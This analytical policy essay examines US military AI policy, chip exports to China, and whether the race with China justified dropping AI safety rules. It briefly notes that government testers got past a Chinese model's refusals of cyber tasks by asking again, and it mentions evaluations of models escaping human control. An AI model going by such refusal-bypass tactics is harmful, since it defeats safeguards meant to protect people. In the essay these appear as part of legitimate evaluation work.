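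| Suppliers' own limits on use | "Any lawful use" must replace them | Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against Trump's policy |
| October 2024 framework | No mention | Apparently rescinded |
| Biden–Xi statement | No mention | No public withdrawal by either country |

Experts disagree about how large the change was. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes Trump's memorandum as a decisive shift from cautious governance to fast adoption. Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* finds "more continuity than change." Horowitz, by then at the Council on Foreign Relations, had served in Biden's Pentagon, so he had no partisan reason to play down the change. He said the update to the directive was already expected, but he doubted whether this White House would carry out a policy of responsible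 AI.

The text supports Horowitz on standards. Trump required military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". By "steerable" he meant that people can shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue given objectives, which is close to the usual definition of alignment. So five months after Hegseth told staff to accept imperfect alignment, the president asked agencies to do more research on something very close to alignment. Later rules also kept some caution. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, approved in August, that requires human review when AI changes safety-critical code.

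The safeguards look weaker in practice than on paper. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The Pentagon had authorised the posts in 2023, so some vacancies may predate Hegseth's memorandum.

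### The dispute with Anthropic

The contract rule led to an open conflict in February and March 2026. Anthropic, which supplied AI to the Pentagon, refused to drop its bans on using its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission to use them for all lawful purposes. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems, and turned to other companies. Liang calls the Pentagon's actions against the company "unprecedented".

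Competition with China gives the Pentagon a reasonable argument for loosening the limits on military AI. A military that depends on a private company's model would not want the company to restrict or disable the model during a war. Trump's June memorandum says no company may have that power, and calls for a supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict". Autonomous weapons could also matter greatly in a war with China, where jamming might cut the link between a drone and its operator.

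But the argument from competition with China does not apply to the surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon also hurt its ability to compete by pushing away Anthropic, a leading developer, when Hegseth wanted soldiers to have the latest models within a month. Horowitz asked how the United States would benefit from losing Anthropic's talent and technology. A government concerned mainly with China would have had a strong incentive to compromise, such as by accepting the limit on surveillance and buying another company's model for weapons. The dispute looks more like a fight over who decides how the government may use AI than an effort to compete with China.

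### The summit in Spain

The third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding declaration of 20 principles, and that the United States and China both declined.

The earlier summits are evidence against the idea that the United States and China refused to sign in A Coruña because neither would accept limits that the other rejected. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a similar document although China did not, so China's absence had not stopped Biden's officials. Ukraine, which was fighting a war with drones, signed in A Coruña, as did South Korea. Military danger alone therefore did not prevent a country from signing, although the principles were not binding and required little of signatories. The American refusal also resembles the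 one in Paris a year earlier, when the Trump administration objected to international governance in general.

### Speed, Ukraine and China

Hegseth's memorandum is closer to the race argument than most of the civilian texts. He wrote of a "lead over our adversaries" and an "AI arms race". He also wrote that military AI would be a race and "therefore speed wins", in the same paragraph as the line on imperfect alignment. The passages on cutting rules in the 2025 AI Action Plan, by contrast, did not mention a rival. Hegseth did not name China either, at least in the public text, but China is the obvious competitor in military AI.

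Hegseth gave different reasons in the passage on "any lawful use". Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he objected to diversity programmes, "social ideology" and suppliers' restrictions, and mentioned no adversary. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum similarly blamed Biden's policy for "ideological mandates" and dependence on single suppliers. Trump did write in the memorandum itself that competitors were deploying autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but he presented this as a contrast with American practice, not as a reason to drop human oversight.

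Competition with China could have been a cause, since Hegseth wrote a year after DeepSeek released R1. But fear of China's military was not new. Seven months after Hicks reissued the directive on autonomous weapons, she launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, and said openly that its purpose was to offset the size of China's forces. She wanted speed for the same reason that Hegseth later implied, but she kept the senior reviews.

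Some members of Congress, facing the same competition with China as Hegseth, have also tried to expand military AI while keeping safeguards. On 10 June 2026 the Republican-led Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. The bill would also write the directive's review process into law, require that operators be able to stop a weapon, and ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Liang reports that its passage through Congress was uncertain and that the House version left more to the Pentagon's discretion.

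Even without competition with China, a general wish for speed could have produced much of the memorandum. On 28 September Hegseth signed another memorandum, on drone defences, in which he told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, he also wanted legal reviews of counter-drone weapons finished within ten days. Many armed groups can now buy drones, so this urgency did not depend on a race with China.

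Two days later Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and robots through the armed forces. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* attributes the decision to the high cost of conventional weapons and the war in Ukraine, where drones cause an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange".

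Still, the wish for speed is partly tied to rivalry. Speed has military value only in relation to an opponent, and China is the only country that could plausibly match the United States in AI. If China had been far behind, Hegseth could have cited Ukraine to justify buying drones quickly, but he would have had less reason to deploy every new language model within a month and tolerate its faults. A dislike of outside restrictions explains the contract rule and the treatment of Anthropic well, but not the seven projects or the monthly measurements of speed.

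Outsiders know only part of China's military plans. CNAS reports that the People's Liberation Army has been looking to integrate language models into its command and intelligence systems, which shows interest but not how far the work has gone. Hegseth's memorandum has a classified annex, and he may have seen intelligence that would make rivalry a stronger explanation than the public record suggests. He may equally have assumed the worst because he knew little. Either the intelligence or the assumption could have influenced him, but neither would explain why he also complained about diversity programmes.

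Rivalry was a *contributing cause* of the Pentagon's greater tolerance of risk. Hegseth would probably have pushed for faster adoption anyway, but competition with China gave him a reason to accept less reliable systems across the department. In the ban on suppliers' restrictions and the dispute with Anthropic, rivalry was *mostly justification*. The revised directive on autonomous weapons will help test the "contributing cause" grade. If the Pentagon drops the senior reviews and its internal drafts cite Chinese weapons that the United States could not otherwise match in time, rivalry may be the main cause. If the drafts mainly cite the burden of paperwork, "contributing cause" may overstate rivalry's role.

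## Do US decisions on chip exports fit the rivalry explanation?

On 13 January 2026, four days after Hegseth signed his AI strategy, the Commerce Department made it easier for Chinese companies to buy the H200, one of Nvidia's most powerful AI chips. Export controls offer the most direct way to apply the consistency test, although they are not safety commitments. Reporting safety tests takes an American developer some staff time, while a shipment of advanced chips directly increases what a Chinese developer can build. One would therefore expect a government that put the race with China first to restrict chip exports before it dropped safety tests.

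### How chips limit what a country can do

Training a large model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, so the time it takes depends on the supply of fast chips. An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At a third of that speed, 10,000 of them would need almost a year to perform 10²⁶ operations, the size at which Biden's order required training runs to be reported. A company with 75,000 could finish in under seven weeks. With 10,000 of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, the same run would take nearly six years.

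Developers also need chips to run a finished model, because every answer to a user takes computation. A country short of good chips can connect larger numbers of weak ones, find more efficient methods or rent computing power abroad. All three help, but connecting weak chips wastes electricity and time, and renting abroad depends on other governments.

### The decisions

| Date | US decision | Effect on China's access |
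|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Restrict the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Drop Biden's worldwide chip rule without a replacement | Direct sales still restricted; renting abroad still possible |
| July 2025 | Allow the H20 again | Looser |
| November 2025 | Suspend a rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Looser |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Allow the H200, with conditions | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restrict renting through foreign data centres | Tighter |

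Biden issued the AI diffusion rule, which covered chip exports worldwide, a week before he left office. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, explain that it divided countries into three groups. Close allies faced almost no restrictions, and countries under arms embargoes, including China, remained barred from buying the chips. Other countries could buy most of the chips they wanted, but purchases for very large computing clusters faced extra checks or were banned.

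In May 2025, days before companies had to comply with the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The department called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", according to Finance News Network's *Trump to scrap Biden-era AI chip export curbs*. Seven Republican senators had warned that the rule would drive foreign customers to "unregulated cheap substitutes" from China. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* adds that the older controls on China stayed in force, and that Commerce warned companies that using Huawei's AI chips could break American law.

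The US restricted exports of the H20 chip, then allowed them within three months. Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025) linked the release of the chip to efforts to gain leverage in trade talks with Beijing and to promote American AI. The link to trade was explicit in November 2025, when the Commerce Department suspended a rule for one year that extended its trade blacklists to companies at least half-owned by those already listed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced the suspension as part of the negotiations with China, according to K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025).

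Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a 25 per cent cut. The chip is about six times as powerful as the H20, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the chips had to travel from Taiwan through the United States, where customs could collect the money as an import duty. Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift* (2026), a post by a data-centre services company, notes that on the day of Trump's announcement prosecutors unsealed a case involving $160 million worth of smuggled Nvidia chips, including H200s.

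The January rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced a presumption that officials would refuse a licence with a case-by-case review. Sellers had to meet several conditions:

- Exports must not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from products meant for American users.
- Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
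- An independent American laboratory had to check the chips' performance.
- The Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.

The administration also approved sales of advanced chips to the Gulf. Trump promoted large data-centre projects during a visit to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in May 2025, and the Commerce Department later authorised sales of tens of thousands of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to state-backed companies in both countries. These sales do not strengthen China unless Chinese users get the chips or access to their computing power. The sales could be explained by a desire to increase exports, but also by a desire to keep Huawei out of the region.

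### What reached China

The Commerce Department approved far more chips than China received. By 11 May 2026, it had licensed 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million requested. These figures come from a House committee report summarised in the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which the Pentagon says have ties to the Chinese military.

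Beijing then blocked most of the deliveries. In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese approval, according to anonymous sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in China sales of its Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, for the quarter that ended on 25 October.

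CNA reported that an eight-chip H200 server cost about $900,000 in mainland China in late October, three times the price a year earlier. The earlier price was less than $40,000 per chip, including the server. At that price, the quarter's $2.4 billion in revenue would represent roughly 65,000 chips, a small fraction of the approved total, so most of the Hong Kong stockpile was probably not included in that revenue.

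On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China and gave no reason.

There are few estimates of how much the sales could add to China's computing power. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* (2026) calculated that the January rule would let China buy about 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, twice what Chinese factories could make in 2026. Commerce approved almost exactly that many. The comparison is rough, because Introl is not a research body and Chinese production is hard to measure. If the estimate is right, the 65,000 or so chips sold in the autumn quarter equalled about a seventh of a year's Chinese output, and the Hong Kong stockpile would add more than a full year's output.

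Renting computing power mattered more than these purchases. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that remote access to foreign data centres supplied 24 per cent of China's AI computing power, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports that the institute expected this share to reach nearly a third by the end of 2027, with smuggled chips supplying another 7 per cent. This gap in the export controls existed before Trump returned to office. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of Biden's diffusion rule, the analyst Dylan Patel said that Chinese companies were already renting from American cloud providers and using new data centres in Malaysia. The Trump administration dropped that rule and left the gap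 open for eighteen months afterwards.

### The case for selling

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, gave the government's stated reason for the H200 sales in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). He said that selling the chip "under controlled conditions" would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

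There is a reasonable case for selling China some advanced chips. A complete ban would give Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a protected market, where revenue and customer feedback would help them improve. If Chinese developers could buy Nvidia's chips instead, they would keep writing software for those chips, and Washington could later cut off the supply. The sales would also fund American companies' research, while the best chips stayed out of China. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, and Trump never agreed to sell Blackwell chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials seem to have concluded that such sales could slow China's progress toward making its own chips.

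On this theory, the administration was competing with China by selling it chips. The theory also explains the end of the diffusion rule, the Gulf sales and the warning against Huawei's chips, since all three could increase the American share of the world market.

Beijing's response is the best evidence in favour. CNA attributes the import limits to concern about dependence on American technology, so Chinese officials apparently took that danger seriously. But their response also defeated the policy. They told companies to use H200s for training and prefer Chinese chips for running models, so China could get some American chips where they were most useful and still keep most of its market for its own manufacturers. Even before Commerce issued the January rule, the White House adviser David Sacks had said China was "rejecting" the H200, according to a note in Roy (2026), *Nvidia H200 Chip China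 Export Review Process Eased by the US*.

The claim about research money is weak. Nvidia's $2.4 billion from China was about 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue that quarter, which Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) gives as $107.6 billion. The company returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in the same quarter, so it was not short of money for research. Chinese sales would have been larger if Beijing had allowed them, but the administration could not count on that.

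Renting also creates more dependence than selling. When a Chinese company rents American chips in Malaysia, the owner keeps the hardware, and Washington can make the owner cut off the company's access. A government that wanted to keep China dependent would have had reason to allow rentals and restrict purchases. The administration instead allowed purchases in January 2026 and restricted rentals in November.

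### The critics

Senators from both parties objected as early as the H20's release. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told Semafor that "all they're doing is helping China" and suspected that "some CEOs talked the president into it". Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, accused Trump of helping "a giant corporation make big money". Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, was more sympathetic. He didn't want China to have chips close to the frontier but worried that blocking the H20 could help Chinese competitors.

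Experts made similar objections to the H200 sales, warning that the chips would help China modernise its armed forces and erode the American lead, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

Congress has tried to take some of these decisions away from the administration. The House passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Another proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require chips to report their location. Nvidia opposes that requirement, although it has built software that can report a chip's location. Reuters reported in late November that Congress might add the act to its annual defence bill.

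### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, the administration restricted Chinese companies' renting of advanced chips abroad. Its new rule requires a licence to supply or use these chips in any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at the equivalent of about 750 H200s. Six months earlier, the Commerce Department had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The new rule also requires licences for chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and formally cancels the diffusion rule.

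In Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the rule "the first good-faith effort" in a year and a half to close loopholes in the chip export restrictions. The president of Tencent said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The rule's effect will depend on enforcement, and it exempts chips that shops and social media use for recommendation systems.

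Commerce had a legal excuse for some of the delay. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, and it had supported Lawler's bill, apparently believing it needed new authority. But it issued the rule before that bill became law.

The immediate trigger for the rule was a scandal at Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for diverting chips to China. Bessent had wanted tighter controls for months, with support from Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Lutnick, whose department issues the rules, preferred a less restrictive approach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead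 of AI talks with China* (2026). In an unusual step, Commerce announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the department to act.

Trump did not publicly side with either of his two secretaries. He told reporters that "one view is you don't want to insult China" and the other is to "do what you have to do", and that neither was wrong or right. After the rule appeared, he helped Huang return to Nvidia, and Bessent said that sales of the older chips needed no further restriction.

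### What the record shows about motive

No single strategy explains these decisions. Rivalry probably explains why Trump refused to sell Blackwell chips to China, since Nvidia had asked for permission and he had allowed it to sell the H200. It also explains why Bessent wanted to restrict renting. But the government suspended the blacklist rule as a concession in trade talks, and the H200 sales followed both trade negotiations and months of lobbying by Huang. The 25 per cent payment gave the government a financial interest in those sales. Some officials may sincerely have believed that selling would keep China dependent, but that belief does not explain why the policy changed with the trade talks, or why renting became unacceptable only after Bessent prevailed over Lutnick.

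Trump seems to have treated competition with China as one aim among several, and to have repeatedly put exports and good relations with Xi ahead of it. This counts against rivalry as the main cause of the retreats from safety, most clearly for the order against state AI laws. Trump signed that order, which appealed to a race with adversaries, three days after announcing the H200 chip sales to China. The chip decisions are weaker evidence about the revocation of Biden's AI order in January 2025, because the administration's first move on chips for China, that April, tightened export controls.

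## Would keeping the commitments have cost the United States its lead?

The race argument may have moved some officials without being correct. Written out in full, it has four steps:

1. The United States and China are in a race, and the winner will gain a decisive and lasting advantage.
2. China is close enough to win.
3. Safety rules slow American companies enough to change the result.
4. China would not slow down in turn.

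China is close behind the United States in AI. But the rules that Trump revoked would hardly have slowed American companies, so the argument from competition with China fails for those rules even if its other claims are true. The argument is stronger against rules that nobody had yet adopted, such as a mandatory wait before each release.

### Is there a decisive prize?

Marc Andreessen wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance", as quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Vance has warned that if America paused AI development for safety, its people could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." David Sacks defended chip exports to the Gulf by citing the need "to win the AI race", according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*.

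These men do not all mean the same thing by winning. Sacks meant market share, and a confidential report to the Commerce Department does not make an American product less attractive to a customer in Riyadh. Vance was talking about a pause, which none of the commitments of 2023 and 2024 included. Andreessen's claim is the broadest, and it depends on the winner keeping its advantage. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real but questions whether the winner would gain a permanent advantage.

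Two law professors, Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson, give the fullest reply in their essay *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Lawfare, May 2026). They argue that AI has no equivalent of the Moon landing. A country that is ahead one year can be behind the next, and it could make its lead permanent only by using it to cripple the other country, which few supporters of the race would openly propose.

Arbel and Tokson also argue that knowledge about AI spreads to competitors. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept the methods secret. But competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make the most advanced chips have lasted for decades, because those technologies depend on factories and skills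 that are hard to copy. America's lead in chips may prove as durable, but it does not depend on skipping safety tests.

Self-improvement is the best reason to believe that the leader in AI would gain a decisive advantage. An AI system that could do AI research might build a better successor, which would build a better one again, so that a small head start became a large one. The size of the lead depends on how capability grows. Suppose that capability doubles every six months in both countries and that China is eight months behind. American systems are then always about two and a half times as capable (2 to the power 8/6). If growth slows to a fixed amount every six months, the ratio shrinks towards one. The ratio grows only if the doubling time keeps getting shorter.

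Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improving AI will lead to runaway progress, because returns to research usually diminish and because hardware and electricity limit how fast AI can improve. Nobody can rule it out, however, and if it happened, a lead of a few months could matter enormously. Missing a fault in a model would also be most dangerous then. Biden's order asked companies for test results on self-replication, a danger that self-improving systems would make more serious.

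Deciding whether to keep the rules requires estimating how much they raise the chance of losing to China and how much they raise the chance of catching a catastrophic fault. Defenders of the race argument can say that even a small chance of losing would justify giving up a few rules, but by the same reasoning, even a small chance of catching such a fault would justify the small amount of paperwork the rules require.

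### How far behind is China?

Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report*, the research institute Epoch AI, and American and British government testers have measured the gap.

| Measure | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Arena user ratings, cited in the AI Index | March 2026 | 2.7 per cent |
| Epoch AI's capability index, Chinese against American models | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
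| Epoch AI's index, open against closed models | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| British cyber tests of two open Chinese models | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Private investment in AI | 2025 | The United States invested 23 times as much |

The smallest gap comes from Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If the leading model is rated about 1,500, a gap of 2.7 per cent is roughly 40 points, and visitors would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. The percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6 per cent without changing any votes. Many everyday questions are also too easy to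 show which of two good models is better.

The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) compares the 2.7 per cent gap with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The older figures are a range in different units, so they probably come from other tests. China has certainly narrowed the gap since then, but the comparison exaggerates by how much.

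Time lags are easier to interpret because they measure how long ago American developers reached the level that Chinese developers have reached now. Epoch AI's figure of four months compares open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. The best open models in its data are Chinese, but the figure is still only a rough guide to China's lag. It may also be a little low. The average gap was 8 points on the index, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points take about seven months. The two figures can differ because the best score rises in jumps, and a model that has just passed an old record looks only a few months behind.

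The British figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI). On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as an American model released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks, it matched one released almost seven months before it. AISI warns that the results cover only hacking skills and do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

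American private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in 2025, against $12.4 billion in China, though CIW's *China closes the AI model gap* points out that Chinese state funds complicate the comparison. The gap in investment is large but the gap in results is small, which suggests that Chinese developers are efficient, that they copy a good deal, or both.

All these measures concern models and the money behind them. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that national power depends more on using AI throughout the economy, and that China may already be years ahead in ports, factories and hospitals. If so, rules on testing frontier models barely affect the lead that matters most.

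China trails by roughly four to eight months on difficult tasks. The gap is also a weak test of whether Biden's reporting rule held American companies back. If it had, they should have pulled further ahead after Trump ended it in January 2025. Instead, the gap narrowed on cyber tasks, where AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in 2026. Faster Chinese progress could have hidden an American gain, but there is no sign of one.

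### What would the rules have cost?

When the Commerce Department proposed turning Biden's reporting duty into a regulation in September 2024, it estimated that the reports would take all the companies a combined 5,000 hours a year (Federal Register, 2024). It put the number of companies above the thresholds at between zero and 15 and described them all as "well-resourced technology companies".

Each quarter, a company would have emailed the department about any large training run planned for the next six months. It would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and 7 days to reply to follow-up questions. The draft did not require the company to stop training or hold back a release in the meantime.

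Divided among 15 companies, 5,000 hours comes to 333 hours each, or about eight weeks' work for one employee. Commerce did not estimate an hourly cost, so the table uses assumed rates of $200 for the company's own staff and $500 for expensive lawyers and engineers. The last row also uses ten times as many hours, in case Commerce underestimated the work.

| Assumption | Total hours a year | Cost per hour | Companies | Cost per company | Share of yearly hardware cost |
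|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official estimate | 5,000 | $200 | 15 | $67,000 | 0.009% |
| Fewer companies, costlier staff | 5,000 | $500 | 5 | $500,000 | 0.07% |
| Ten times the official hours | 50,000 | $500 | 5 | $5 million | 0.7% |

The last column gives the cost as a share of spending by a company just large enough to train a reportable model in under seven weeks, which takes about 75,000 H200 chips. At $40,000 a chip, roughly the per-chip price of servers in China in 2025, the hardware costs $3 billion, or $750 million a year if it lasts four years. This leaves out salaries and electricity, so the true shares are smaller. The largest developers spend far more.

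Testing costs more than reporting, but neither the order nor the draft regulation set a minimum amount. AISI puts the computing cost of one long simulated attack by Claude Opus 4.6 at about $85, so a thousand attempts would cost about $85,000. Skilled staff are the main expense. Britain's institute, which tests models from several developers, costs at most about $90 million a year. If 15 American companies each had to fund an institute that size, the total would be $1.35 billion, or about 0.5 per cent of American private investment in AI in 2025. The smallest company would face a real burden, since $90 million would add 12 per cent to its yearly hardware bill. But leading developers already test their own models, so the extra cost would be much lower.

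Delay matters more in a race, and reporting caused almost none. A company that waited 30 days before each release would bring every model out a month late, which would cut an eight-month lead to seven. The delays would add up only if the company also stopped work on its next model while it waited. If it normally released a model every six months, each cycle would then take seven months, and it would lose about three and a half months of progress over two years. If China kept its pace, the eight-month lead would disappear in a little under five years.

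Cruz and Sacks therefore have a reasonable case against rules that make developers stop and wait. Cruz warned against European-style regulation, and Sacks against overzealous testing that delays new models. Both warnings apply much more to a licensing system than to a requirement to email a quarterly report. They could answer that reporting was the first step towards licensing, since Biden had asked for recommendations on regulating models. But they could oppose licensing when somebody proposes it without ending the reports.

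The draft rule had faults. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), from a Washington technology think tank, agreed that the information would help the government but called computing power a poor guide to risk. Epoch AI's estimates support that criticism. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, the best Chinese model CAISI had tested by the end of 2025, with about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, one twenty-fourth of the threshold. Even GPT-5 may have needed only 6.6 × 10²⁵, also below the threshold, though Epoch AI calls that figure speculative. If it is right, the rule would have missed GPT-5, and the government would have learned less than Biden hoped, though the burden on American companies would also have been lighter than the rule's opponents feared.

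ITIF also worried about open-source projects, but the threshold was far above what most of them can afford. Espionage was a more serious danger. Commerce called the reports "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to store them. Theft of the reports could have helped China more than the time spent on paperwork, and the estimate of 5,000 hours does not include that risk.

### What do China's own rules require?

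China had binding rules on AI before the United States did. Its regulators began with recommendation algorithms, the software that selects what people see on apps, and moved on to synthetic media and chatbots. Most of the rules combine political control with ordinary consumer protection.

| Subject | In force since | Political control | Protection of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Promote "mainstream values"; register algorithms that can sway public opinion | Let users turn off personal recommendations; protect children and delivery workers |
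| Synthetic media | January 2023 | No fake news or content that threatens the state | Label misleading media; get consent before altering someone's face or voice |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | Output must uphold "core socialist values"; security assessment of services that can sway opinion | Lawful training data, privacy, and steps against discrimination |
| Labels on AI content | September 2025 | Makes content easier to trace | Tells people that AI made it |

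None of these rules requires a developer to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or could escape human control. The generative AI rule also exempts models that a company does not offer to the Chinese public, so it does not cover research.

Chinese developers have had to pass an official assessment before launching a chatbot, a requirement American developers never faced under Biden. Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed within months of the frontier, which suggests that a country can impose rules and still compete. Supporters of the race argument can fairly object that checking a chatbot for forbidden political opinions shows little about how burdensome it would be to test it for dangerous skills, and that China might have caught up sooner without the rules.

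Safety in the sense of Biden's order has only recently gained ground in China. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a policy document from September 2026, explicitly covers loss of control, and officials have announced plans for a law on the whole life cycle of AI. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg opinion column, describes a similar change among companies:

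- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model with outside tests of severe risks, the first by a major Chinese AI company.
- DeepSeek hired an outside evaluator to check whether V4 Pro could escape human control.
- Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights in stages.
- Alibaba added safeguards to its newest flagship model and kept the more powerful version closed.

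The companies started from a low base. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, in which developers published safety reports for 3.6 per cent, or about 31. Government testers also met few obstacles in Chinese models that summer. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, but AISI got round the refusals by asking again. The companies' new practices make it harder to argue that Chinese developers will ignore safety whatever Americans do, but they are voluntary and a few months old, so they don't prove that China would match an American slowdown.

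### Would China slow down if the United States did?

If the United States slowed down, China might slow down too, without choosing to. In Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026), a scholar of international relations argues that American advances speed up China's. Chinese developers have perhaps a tenth of America's computing power and make up for it partly by distillation, in which they train a model on the answers of a stronger one. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's claim that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, compares America to a speedboat and China to the water-skier behind it, who slows down when the boat does.

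Suppose that an American rule delays new models by *d* months and that China depends on American models for a share *s* of its progress. The rule then delays China by *s* × *d* months, so the American lead shrinks by only (1 − *s*) × *d* months. If the delay is one month and the share is one half, the lead shrinks by about two weeks. If Sheehan's picture were exactly right, *s* would be 1 and the lead would not shrink.

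The share is surely below 1. Chinese companies have made their own advances, especially in getting good results from little computing power, and Arbel and Tokson say that o1 shifted the competition towards algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate instead of following. The share would also fall if American companies got better at blocking distillation. They could do that without slowing down, so the speedboat argument supports better security as much as it supports caution.

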